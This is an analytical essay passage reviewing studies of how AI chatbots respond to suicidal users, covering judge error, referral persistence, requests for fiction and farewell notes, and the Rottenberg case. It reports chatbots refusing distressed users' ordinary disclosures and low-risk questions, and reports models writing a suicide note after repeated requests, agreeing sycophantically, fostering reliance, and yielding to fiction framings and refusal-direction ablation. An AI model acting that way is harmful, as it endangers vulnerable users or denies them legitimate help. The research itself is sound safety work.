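The VERA-MH judges did slightly worse than this. Depending on the model used as judge, they caught 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put at "high potential for harm". Bentley and colleagues' counts imply that GPT-4o correctly did not flag 95% to 98% of the rest. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96% would turn a true rate of 1% into a measured rate of 4.8%, and a true rate of 75% into 61%.

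The judge's false positives can therefore outnumber the real cases of a rare behaviour. A model that never showed the behaviour would still score 2% in the first example, so a difference between 2% and 3% could come entirely from the judge. Correcting for this afterwards is difficult because the result depends heavily on the judge's exact specificity. A measured rate of 2.9% implies a true rate of 1% if the specificity is 98%, but about 2.1% if it is 99%. Few checks are large enough to distinguish a specificity of 98% from one of 99%.

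Having people reread the flagged conversations helps more. If judges flagged 2.9% of 50,000 conversations, people could read all 1,450 in about 240 hours, at ten minutes each, and discard the false alarms. This wouldn't find cases the judges missed, but outsiders can search the released transcripts for those.

The same errors can't explain the large gap between old and new models. Transluce found that GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 69% to 82% of conversations, against 2% to 36% for the newest models. A judge that makes the same errors on every model makes the differences between them look smaller, by 12% in the first example. To create a gap, the judge would have to treat old and new models very differently. In the narrowest case, 36% against 69%, if both models really had a rate of 36%, the judge would have to wrongly flag more than half of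 the older model's harmless conversations and none of the newer one's. The differences between chatbots in the VERA-MH check give no reason to expect errors on that scale.

The finding that recent models almost never endorse suicide is also fairly reliable. False alarms can only raise a measured rate, so a rate near zero can include few of them. Missed cases could make the rate too low, but a judge that caught 80% of them would still report at least 0.8% if the true rate were 1%. The judge would have to miss nearly every case for a common behaviour to look almost absent. That seems unlikely for open endorsement, which is explicit in the text, and more likely for subtler encouragement spread over several replies.

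### A behaviour is not an outcome

However accurate the judge is, the scores measure only what models write. The users are simulated, so the study has no data on whether people recover, get worse or die. Its percentages therefore can't be used to tell whether the newer models have prevented any deaths.

Transluce describes a measured behaviour as a proxy for harm. The link between the two is strongest for the seven clinically validated behaviours, because experts understand how these affect people in crisis. Even for these, advice from a chatbot may not affect someone as advice from a friend or crisis counsellor would. The link is much weaker for the exploratory behaviours. A story about the user's own death might reinforce a suicide plan, or it might let someone express a feeling they can't tell anyone. Counting such stories can't show which happens more often.

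A model with a higher rate of a behaviour isn't necessarily more harmful. One model might reinforce delusions in 10% of conversations but persist for all ten replies, while another does so in 20% of conversations but only in a single careless sentence. The first may well be more dangerous despite its lower rate.

Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* openly acknowledges the same limitation. The study drew on a sample of therapists and tested an open model called OLMo-2-32b. Sentio says its results concern how well the model follows clinical guidelines, not measured effects on real users, and that later work still has to account for a hazard that appears only in some circumstances. The best defence of Transluce's approach is that a developer doesn't need to know how many people a reply has injured before training a model to stop writing it.

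Measuring outcomes directly would be very hard. If a safer chatbot reduced the share of users who attempt suicide in a year from 1% to 0.8% (both figures are invented), a trial would need about 35,000 people in each group to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. It would also be unethical to assign people in crisis to the chatbot that researchers believed was worse. The models might be obsolete before the trial ended, since all 77 variants in Transluce's study came out within 26 months. Researchers could instead follow people who already use different chatbots, but those groups may differ in how ill they are to begin with. For now, rates of behaviour are good evidence of which replies developers need to fix, but they can't reliably show how many people those replies have harmed.

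## Open suicidal crisis: encouragement and referral to human help

Explicit encouragement means openly endorsing suicide or urging the user towards it, for example by agreeing with a despairing user that death is the best way out. A judge can usually recognise it from the reply alone.

A chatbot can also fail a suicidal user without encouraging suicide. It may give dangerous information in a neutral tone, or not mention the risk, for example by offering only CV tips to someone who has lost their job and writes that they see no future. It may also fulfil an indirect request, such as one for a farewell note. These replies can look harmless on their own, so a judge has to read what the user wrote earlier to see the problem.

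Transluce's main finding is that there were "almost no instances" of newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. The newer models also helped users reach human support significantly more often than older models did. Transluce's announcement gives no figure for either result, so it is unclear how many instances "almost no instances" includes.

### Giving information

Before 2026, the best-known test of how chatbots handle suicide focused on the information they give. Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, and his colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide and put each one to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. Thirteen clinicians had rated each question by how much a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* that no chatbot directly answered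 the questions in the highest risk category. In the next-highest category, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

Refusing isn't always safe. Gemini answered only 25% of the very low-risk questions, such as those about statistics, and ChatGPT often declined requests for online support. When ChatGPT referred people to a hotline, it gave an outdated number.

The RAND study tested chatbots from late 2024 on single questions, without any surrounding conversation. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) put the same 30 questions to newer models. On questions in the second-highest risk category, GPT-5 answered directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%, while DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. So, at least within OpenAI's GPT-5 series, newer versions did not steadily become more careful about giving information. These results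 are compatible with Transluce's, because a model can answer factual questions too freely and still never tell a user to die. Transluce also tested models released well after these.

### What "almost never" can mean

Suppose that a model variant shows no explicit encouragement in 650 conversations, which is the average number per variant in Transluce's study. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of seeing no case in *n* independent conversations would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

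(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 650 conversations, the bound is 3/650, or about 0.46%. One observed case would raise it to about 0.73%.

The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, but each simulated user held about four of them. If the repeats added no information, the bound would be 3/157, or about 1.9%. If repeats had a correlation of 0.75, as they did in SIM-VAIL, the 650 conversations would be equivalent to about 200 independent ones (650 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.75)), and the bound would be 1.5%. Some of the simulated users were also manic or psychotic rather than suicidal. If only half of the users gave a model any occasion to encourage suicide, these bounds would all double.

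Repeating the same questions many times can still give a misleading result. When Stamatis and colleagues put the six riskiest RAND questions to GPT-5.1, it answered directly 14% of the time on average. Nearly all of these answers came from one question, which it answered directly in 81% of runs. Without that question, the test would have found almost no direct answers, however many times the team repeated the other five.

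Stamatis and colleagues argue that many safety tests are too small and too uniform to catch rare but serious failures. If a model encouraged suicide in one conversation in a thousand, about half the time a test of 650 independent conversations would include no such case (0.999⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.52). They recommend checking real conversations as well, and did so for Ash, a mental health app. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

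Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. The paper applies the rule of three to the 600 and concludes that Ash misses a person at risk in at most 0.50% of all conversations. This bound is correct, but it is low mainly because few conversations involved any risk. For users who are at risk, the sample is only six conversations, and the result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The rest of the audit is more informative. Among 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of risk that Ash's separate safety filter had missed, and the model itself had supplied crisis resources in 77.

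These upper bounds can't be used to estimate how many real people are harmed. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.46% of that group would be about 5,500 people and 1.9% about 23,000. But an upper bound is the highest rate that the data don't rule out, and the same data fit a rate of zero. Real harm could also exceed these figures, because the simulated users don't match the real mix of users and the judges scored replies, not injuries.

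### Referral to human help

A referral directs the user to a person or service outside the conversation, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted friend. Developers have trained models to make referrals. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October 2025, made with more than 170 mental health experts and intended to guide people in distress towards real-world support. By OpenAI's own measure, the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. In January 2026, California began requiring companion chatbots to refer users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

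Current models almost always make a referral when a user is open about suicide. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, each beginning with a plain statement of suicidal thoughts. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Nearly all of these first referrals named a specific resource.

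Hints of suicide risk are much harder for chatbots to handle. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of 18 chatbots in conversations with adolescents, they failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. A prompt that adapted them to teenage users reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but left this figure at 52%. When trained psychologists talked to chatbots for the company Mpathic, almost all the models struggled with subtle signs of risk, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Mpathic sells advice to the leading AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its result agrees with the others.

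*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an article in TIME, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. This seems at first to contradict the progress described above, but the underlying result is narrower. It comes from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test by Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and evaluating AI models. The test covered 25 models and 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors had written the user's messages. Each conversation had its own criteria, about ten on average, which clinicians weighted by importance. A typical criterion might require the model to name the crisis service that suited the situation. Three automated judges then scored the model's final reply.

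In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about resources. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete responses and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered no route at any point. If that sample is typical, models left the user without any route to help in about 2% of the crises they recognised (0.353 × 0.055). Counting only the final reply raises this to about 6%, because some models gave a referral early and then dropped it.

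The median results on the separate parts of the test also fit Transluce's findings well:

| What the criteria covered | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Showing compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Providing resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calming the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Models now avoid harm well but are much weaker at the active parts of crisis support. Transluce compared new models with old ones, whereas DistressBench compares models with what a clinician would want. A model that used to offer nothing and now gives a general hotline number has improved, but it still falls short of the clinician's standard.

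The standard is open to argument. Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, and adjusting for length moved the top model from first place to seventh. Rein and colleagues also showed models their own reply alongside one that met a criterion theirs had missed, and asked which was the better message to send. The models usually picked their own, even though they could identify the reply that met the criterion when given the criterion's wording. This suggests that much of the shortfall comes from the models having a different idea of a good reply rather than lacking ability. The test can't settle the clinical question of whether the clinicians' idea is better for the user.

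More worryingly, the models did not do noticeably better as the danger grew. They met 70.0% of the weighted criteria with users who were planning to harm themselves and 71.9% with users who were already acting.

### Progress on suicide but not on other conditions

The improvement hardly extends beyond suicide and self-harm, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. Northeastern researchers Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca tried to get harmful advice out of eight chatbots on 16 topics, including eating disorders, substance use and bipolar disorder. They sometimes stated the user's intention openly and sometimes disguised it, for example as research for a novel. Most models resisted repeated requests for harmful advice about suicide and self-harm, where the same researchers had earlier found very weak safeguards, but safeguards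 on other topics quickly failed. The most recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each failed 81% of the time on sensitive mental health questions, while Claude did best overall.

These are failure rates under deliberate pressure, so ordinary users would see lower ones. But Stamatis and colleagues found a similar gap with a set of prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. All six general-purpose models in their comparison gave harmful answers more often about eating disorders than about suicide and self-harm:

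| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 40.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 38.1% |

The most likely explanation is that developers trained hardest on the subject that brought lawsuits and public attention. If models had become better at noticing vulnerable people in general, their responses to the other conditions should have improved too. Schoene concludes that companies could build the same protections for eating disorders or substance use, and asks why they haven't.

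In the first column of the table, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 29% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm, which also qualifies Transluce's result of "almost no instances". However, these prompts directly requested risky material, and any potentially harmful content counted as a failure. Transluce's simulated users talked about their own crisis, which gave the model many more reasons to be careful.

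### Whether safer means colder

A model could also avoid harmful replies by withdrawing from the conversation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in OLMo-2-32b, the open model in the research Sentio summarised.

Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients. In each conversation they sent seven messages, each introducing one more risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, in an order that varied between clients. After every reply, they recorded whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, given a specific resource and invited further discussion. Across 829 replies, the model became less likely to invite further discussion as the conversation went on. It also often failed to acknowledge the risk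 factor the client had just mentioned.

Clinicians would consider this a serious fault. Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking people about suicide doesn't put the idea into their heads and may even reduce suicidal thoughts. Someone who finally talks about such thoughts and is dismissed may not try again.

An important weakness of the experiment is that every message added a risk factor, so conversation length and risk rose together, and the model may have been reacting to length alone. A control group of equally long conversations without the risk factors would have helped to separate the two. The experiment also tested only OLMo-2-32b, which is roughly comparable to the small GPT-4o mini, so the results provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

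The more recent test by Nepal and colleagues suggests that most current chatbots don't withdraw in this way. After the first referral, their scripted user declined outside help up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot kept recommending it, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Fourteen of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies to these refusals. They differed enormously in what else they did:

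| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash comes closest to the cold model that critics fear. It almost always repeated its referral but rarely asked whether the user was safe, and offered to keep talking in only 0.7% of its replies. Rein and colleagues found an even colder response in one model, which returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. That model's filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user became more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

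Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, usually stopped recommending outside help after one refusal but asked about the user's safety in every reply. This is warmer but has its own risk. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support (rank correlation −0.80), and a suicidal person who relies on a chatbot may become less likely to turn to anyone else.

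In all five model lines that Nepal and colleagues tested in two consecutive versions, the newer version gave up sooner. Persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's models and only slightly in Claude, where it was already close to zero. This is compatible with Transluce's finding that newer models connect users to human support more often. Transluce compared models across two years and scored whole conversations, so a model that makes one good referral and then stops could plausibly score as well as one that keeps trying.

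Nobody has yet shown how persistent a chatbot should be. The script also makes the task somewhat artificial, because its user refuses in the same words every time and never explains why. A real person might say that they can't afford a therapist or that a crisis line treated them badly before, and a good listener would ask about their reasons. Courses that teach laypeople to respond to a suicidal person strongly emphasize finding out what keeps that person from seeking help. The chatbots asked about such obstacles in 173 of the 8,818 replies in which they urged outside help after a refusal.

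## Indirect requests: fiction, role-play and farewell notes

A user who has turned down a crisis line may then ask the chatbot for something else, such as a short story. If the story is really about the user's own suicide, this is an indirect request, meaning one for a task that bears on the user's own death but doesn't ask for encouragement or a method. Such a request can look ordinary, because novelists need scenes about suicide and people write serious letters to their families for many reasons. The danger depends on who is asking, which the model has to infer from the rest of the conversation.

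Transluce found that recent models handle some kinds of indirect request better than others:

| Kind of request | Example | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | A story whose main character has the user's life and problems | Remain willing to write it; Transluce calls this a grey area |
| Role-play | A scene in which the user plays someone close to death | Still sometimes struggle |
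| Preparation for death | A farewell note, or arrangements for afterwards | Few instances of help remain |

Many of the remaining failures, according to Transluce, arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. It works on the tone and length of a farewell note much as it would for a wedding speech. The transcripts show this pattern but don't show what happens inside the models. The pattern is consistent with a comment by Danielle Schlosser, co-founder of Mpathic, who told Axios that models trained to be helpful usually lean towards agreeing with the user, which goes wrong when the user's goal is harmful.

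Transluce's announcement gives no percentages for these behaviours, and accounts of them differ. Axios reports that most models were too willing to help with creative writing, farewell notes and other tasks, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce more carefully separates fiction, which models still write, from help with death preparation, which has become rare. It also says only that details suggest the fiction may be about the user. Readers of the Axios article alone could easily conclude that chatbots write farewell notes as readily as stories.

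However, a low number of instances doesn't necessarily mean that a variant is unlikely to comply when asked. Suppose, hypothetically, that only ten of the 157 simulated users ever ask for a farewell note. Each variant has about four conversations with each user, so it would get the request about 40 times. If it wrote the note eight times, that would be 1.2% of its 650 conversations but 20% of the requests. The second figure is more useful for judging how the variant responds when a suicidal person asks for a note.

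The grey area also exists outside simulations. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that while she was doing the research, a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing, which included Claude's prediction of how Schwettmann might react. This single anecdote doesn't establish whether the friend was in any danger. But a real friend's reaction is unusual in a purely invented story, and it would have been a good reason for Claude to ask about it.

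Role-play makes it harder for a model to ask whether the user is safe, because it has to drop its character to do so. Words can also mean one thing in the story and another in real life. In his last chat with a role-play bot, a suicidal teenager wrote about coming home to the character, and the bot stayed in character and urged him to come.

Telos, a small research lab, tested a similar situation in May 2026 and described it in *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed*. Each of 12 models went through a five-turn role-play ten times, and in each run the user gradually showed real distress from within the fiction. A score of 1 meant that Telos found none of the failures it was looking for. The four Claude models scored between 0.956 and 1, three OpenAI models scored between 0.516 and 0.669, and the other five models scored 0.337 or less. This is weak evidence, since Telos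 tested only one type of scenario, had not yet published its full method, and included several models that were already old. Claude's good scores also don't show that it is equally careful when asked for fiction, where it isn't playing a character it could drop.

### Mixed responses

A model that complies with an indirect request may give a mixed response, with a crisis line or other support alongside the harmful material. Axios reports that older systems were more likely to supply the material without expressing concern. In tests that the news agency AP covered in 2025, ChatGPT wrote self-harm poems and suicide notes. Across these and other dangerous topics, it also volunteered follow-up information nearly half the time.

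A mixed response is an improvement because it shows the user a way to get help. It also suggests that the model detected the danger, or at least the topic. But the user still gets the note and can copy it without the hotline number. The referral may not mean much either, since all the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested gave one almost automatically.

Transluce found that newer models direct users to human support more often, but they may still write harmful fiction almost as often as older models did. In an invented example, an old model writes such fiction in 60 of 100 conversations and adds support in 10 of those, while a new model writes it in 55 and adds support in 50 of those. Harmful fiction without any support falls from 50% of conversations to 5%, but harmful fiction overall falls only from 60% to 55%.

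### The Rottenberg case

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked in public health, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her family discovered that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. Her mother, Laura Reiley, gave nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations to the US public radio network NPR. NPR's report, *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026), describes their contents.

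Rottenberg used ChatGPT as a therapist called Harry. Reiley explains in RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'* that Rottenberg had found a prompt on Reddit telling the model to act as her personal therapist and, above all, not to betray her confidence. When Rottenberg wrote about her anxiety, Harry gave her reasonable, evidence-based advice. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and told her to talk to a therapist and call 988, the US crisis line. It refused twice to write her suicide note, but when she asked a third time, it wrote the letter she left for her parents.

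Rottenberg had stated the risk explicitly. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the chat log for NPR, said that ChatGPT responded to the request and not necessarily to Rottenberg's state of mind. The two refusals also show why declining most of the time isn't enough. If a model refused such a request 80% of the time, independently at each attempt, someone who asked three times would get the note about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49).

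Reiley doesn't believe that ChatGPT caused her daughter's death. She thinks that without it, other people would have seen more of Sophie's distress, and Sophie might still be alive. Sophie's parents, best friend and human therapist didn't know how bad things were. Reiley also told RNZ that developers could program the chatbot to say it can't write such notes. This would have prevented the letter, but it wouldn't have met her other complaint, that Harry never assessed the risk or questioned Sophie's thinking, as a therapist would.

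In May 2026 OpenAI added a trusted contact feature to ChatGPT. The user names a friend, who has to agree. If ChatGPT later detects a risk of suicide, it encourages the user to contact the friend. OpenAI staff then review the conversation, and if they agree there is a risk, the friend gets an alert. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no data. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert at Johns Hopkins, called the feature a step in the right direction, but a small one, since it leaves the responsibility with the user. Someone who wants a confidant that never tells anyone, as Rottenberg's prompt specified, seems especially unlikely to turn it on.

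### Hard cases

If a novelist who shows no distress asks for a chapter in which a character dies by suicide, this isn't an indirect request by the definition above, because it has nothing to do with the novelist's own death. Refusing would protect nobody and get in the way of legitimate work. The model can still leave out details of method, for the same reason it would in a factual answer.

A user may instead have disclosed suicidal thoughts earlier in the conversation before asking for a story about someone just like themselves. The model then has all the information it needs, provided it still takes the disclosure into account after the subject changes. Nepal and colleagues' results suggest that models do this only some of the time. After their scripted user moved on to medieval history, 53.6% of conversations included another recommendation of outside help. The odds were about ten times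 higher if the user had expressed an intent to act and not just a passive wish to be dead, so the seriousness of the disclosure still affected the models' responses. But a model may also treat the request for a story as unrelated to the disclosure, and if the disclosure was in an earlier chat that the model can't access, the request will look just like the novelist's.

A letter to the user's family is the most ambiguous of these. People write such letters before an operation, during a terminal illness or after years without contact. Refusing every such request would be cruel to many people who aren't suicidal. If the user has also written about being a burden, the letter looks much more like preparation for death. Asking why they want to write it now could often resolve the ambiguity, with little inconvenience to most users. If the answer is worrying, the model could instead offer to help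 write a letter telling the same people how bad things have become.

### The argument against complying

The case for declining an indirect request has three premises:

1. The conversation gives the model enough reason to think that the user is at risk.
2. The text that the user wants would itself add to the risk.
3. Declining the task while staying in the conversation would be better for the user than complying.

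Someone can reject the conclusion by rejecting any one of these, and the evidence for them varies a good deal in strength.

### Whether the conversation shows enough risk

Clinicians can often recognise unstated risk. Mpathic's chief executive, Grin Lord, says most people show it through subtle behaviours over time. Her company built a benchmark called mPACT to test whether chatbots notice these behaviours too. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role-plays about suicide, each lasting 10 to 15 turns, and Mpathic used them to test six major models. According to the technology news site GeekWire, trained clinicians scored every reply by hand and recorded both its helpful and harmful parts.

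Mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the models often recognised distress even when the user didn't state the risk directly, and fell short mainly in the help they then gave. These results are less one-sided than Schlosser's summary that almost all the models struggled with subtle signs of risk. In the suicide conversations, GeekWire mentions weakness on subtle early signs only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, and GPT-5.2 was the best at avoiding harmful replies.

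The clearest evidence of missed cues comes from Mpathic's separate benchmark on eating disorders, where all the models did worse. In one conversation, a user mentioned a recipe with an ingredient that clearly pointed to an eating disorder. The model complimented the user and asked which brand the ingredient was. It treated a symptom as a cooking question, which is the same mistake Transluce describes.

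AI labs pay Mpathic for advice. The company acknowledges that it may have tested some of its clients' models, but says it applies the same standards to everyone. Its finding that models have become safer but need more clinical input is convenient both for its clients and for Mpathic, which sells clinical input. The hand scoring is a strength, but the models tested are no longer the newest.

The strongest objection to this premise is that fiction about suicide is legitimate and common, so even a good detector would mostly flag people who are fine. Suppose that 2% of people who ask for such fiction are at risk, and that a model sees warning signs in 80% of them and in 5% of everyone else. A warning sign then multiplies the odds of risk by 16 (0.80 ÷ 0.05). The odds go from 2:98 to 32:98, which is a probability of about 25%. If the model refused everyone who showed a warning sign, three of every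 four people it turned away would be at no risk. But if the user has already disclosed suicidal thoughts, the odds might start at 1:1, and the same sign would raise the probability to 94%. (All of these figures are invented.)

The premise therefore holds for a user who has disclosed suicidal thoughts, but not for a novelist. In less clear cases, where the chance that a user is suicidal is, say, 25%, the model has good reason to ask how they are but little reason to refuse them a story. A mixed response also weakens the excuse that the model couldn't have detected the risk, because if it adds a crisis line to a farewell note, the possibility of suicide has already affected its reply.

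### Whether the text itself adds to the risk

Research on mental imagery gives the best reason to think that a story could be harmful. Holmes, Crane and colleagues (2007), in *Imagery about suicide in depression*, interviewed 15 patients in remission from depression who had been suicidal. All of them remembered that at their worst moments they had detailed mental images, for example of a future attempt, as well as verbal thoughts. Patients with more severe suicidal thoughts had been more preoccupied with the images, and the images had seemed more real to them. The researchers called these images "flash-forwards", by analogy with the flashbacks of post-traumatic stress.

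*First-Hand Accounts of Suicidal Mental Imagery* reports that later work has linked such images to suicidal behaviour as well as suicidal thoughts. *The Suicidal Intrusions Attributes Scale (SINAS)* explains that the images may include the person's own funeral or loved ones reacting to the news. They can be comforting at first because they seem to offer an escape, and this relief may draw some people towards acting on them. A chatbot that writes a peaceful, detailed story about the user's death and its aftermath gives them much the same imagery, and can make it more vivid on request.

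None of this research tested stories written by chatbots, though. It also doesn't show clearly whether these images make people more suicidal or whether being more suicidal leads people to have more of them. In the interviews in *The Meaning of Mental Imagery in Acute Suicidal Episodes*, some images held people back from suicide while others pushed them towards it, and the same person could respond differently in different situations.

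Defenders of compliance can also argue that writing brings relief. In one experiment, students who wrote about their worst experience were doing better four weeks later than students who only thought about theirs, according to *The Health Benefits of Autobiographical Writing*. But *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* cites a meta-analysis that found no significant long-term effect on depressive symptoms. *Employing open/hidden administration in psychotherapy research* also notes that this kind of writing makes people feel worse in the short term before their well-being improves, and the short term may be what matters for someone in an acute crisis.

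The most direct test is Kovac and Range's *Does Writing About Suicidal Thoughts and Feelings Reduce Them?* (2002). They screened 121 undergraduates for suicidality and had them write for 20 minutes on four days over two weeks. One group wrote about traumatic events and emotions, another reinterpreted theirs, and a control group wrote about harmless topics. Among the 98 who completed the study, the groups didn't differ in suicidality or depression, either after the writing or six weeks later. But with about 33 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large difference (roughly 0.7 standard deviations), so it is evidence against a large effect in either direction but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

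All of these people did their own writing. If the benefit comes from finding words for an experience, a user who receives a finished story may get little of it. Helping users write in their own words and asking about what they have written is closer to what the researchers studied.

Other experiments exposed people to material made by someone else. *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* found no medium or large lasting increase in suicidality after people experienced immersive scenes about suicide, and some symptoms improved slightly. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* summarises a trial in which 266 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide read one of several articles. An article about a layperson's own experience slightly reduced readers' suicide risk for at least a week, and the effect was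 stronger in people with a recent attempt.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that any text about suicide is dangerous. They are less reassuring about indirect requests, because the article was prevention material and neither experiment gave people a story about their own death with their own family in it. What happens in a story probably matters more than its topic. If so, a model could reasonably agree to write about a character who resembles the user and survives the night, but not about one who dies and finds peace.

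The premise has a different basis for farewell notes, because clinicians regard writing one as preparation for suicide and a sign that the person may be moving from thought to action. A model that writes the note completes one step of that preparation. It may also remove a moment when the person would have had to think about the people who will read it, though this is speculation. The argument from relief is also weaker here, because a person can tell their family the same things without a note that assumes they will be dead.

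### Whether declining does better

Refusal can drive people away. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) collects descriptions from users who had come to see a chatbot as a sanctuary and then received a scripted disclaimer or hotline message. Some found it arbitrary or unsettling, and some felt rejected. The paper argues that an abrupt refusal can leave a severely distressed person isolated and so increase the risk of the physical harm it was meant to prevent.

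Some people also value a chatbot because it doesn't alert anyone. One reader quoted in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) said that being able to say openly that they were suicidal, without anyone calling the police, had saved their life. Such accounts deserve serious attention, but they come from people who survived and chose to write in. This reader valued being able to talk, and a chatbot can allow that while declining to write a farewell note.

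The premise is about declining one task while continuing the conversation, and some experimental evidence suggests that models have difficulty doing both. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models more than 3,000 social media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts and self-harm but didn't request anything harmful. Phi-4-mini, a small model, still refused to engage with 21% to 28% of them, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B with 9.5% to 19%. Most of the other models almost never refused.

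To find out why, the team compared the models' internal activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for ordinary harmful requests, none of them about suicide, and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction, *d*, that represents the difference between the two. In Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers then removed the part of each activation, *h*, that lay along this direction:

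*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d̂*) *d̂*

Here *d̂* is *d* scaled to length 1. With that part removed, the models refused fewer of the suicidal posts. This suggests that they were turning away people in distress through the same mechanism they use to reject harmful requests. When someone makes an indirect request after a disclosure, the person needs a reply but the model should decline the task. A mechanism that treats the two alike will tend to either turn the person away or carry out the task.

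An automated judge checked each reply against 29 possible faults, such as ignoring what the person had said or agreeing uncritically. Removing the refusal direction made the models refuse less, but in several cases it increased the share of faulty replies. Telling a model that the post expressed suicidal thoughts also made it engage more, but didn't reliably reduce the faults. A protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and faults. It told the model how to acknowledge the disclosure, check on immediate safety and help the person find support. Models apparently need instructions on how to respond as well as the ability to recognise the risk, which would also explain why a mixed response can contain both a crisis line and a farewell note. The main limitations are that nobody in these posts asked for a story or a note, and that most of the models were small.

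Staying in the conversation usually means asking about suicide directly. Judd and colleagues cite research in favour of asking, and *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes a randomised trial that supports it. Students in the trial who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than students who didn't. High-risk students who answered the questions were less distressed than those in the control group.

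Staying in the conversation can also go wrong. In one of Nepal and colleagues' conversations, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers to a user who disclosed suicidal thoughts. When the user declined and said they would rather keep talking to Claude, it replied that it was there and wasn't going anywhere. It asked about the user's safety but didn't mention outside help again. Such a reply could encourage the kind of reliance that Reiley believes kept her daughter from confiding in other people.

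None of the 17 chatbots in that test did all four of these things: keep recommending help, attend to the user's safety, be clear about its own limits, and ask what was stopping the user from seeking help. So the third premise compares compliance with a kind of reply that current models rarely give. When a user asks for a farewell note after a disclosure, even a clumsy refusal is probably better than compliance, because the note is part of the preparation and the user loses little without it. The choice is less clear for fiction, because a blunt refusal might end the only conversation a user is having about their suicidal thoughts. A model that can't decline warmly may do less harm by asking about the story first.

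## Reinforcing delusions and mania

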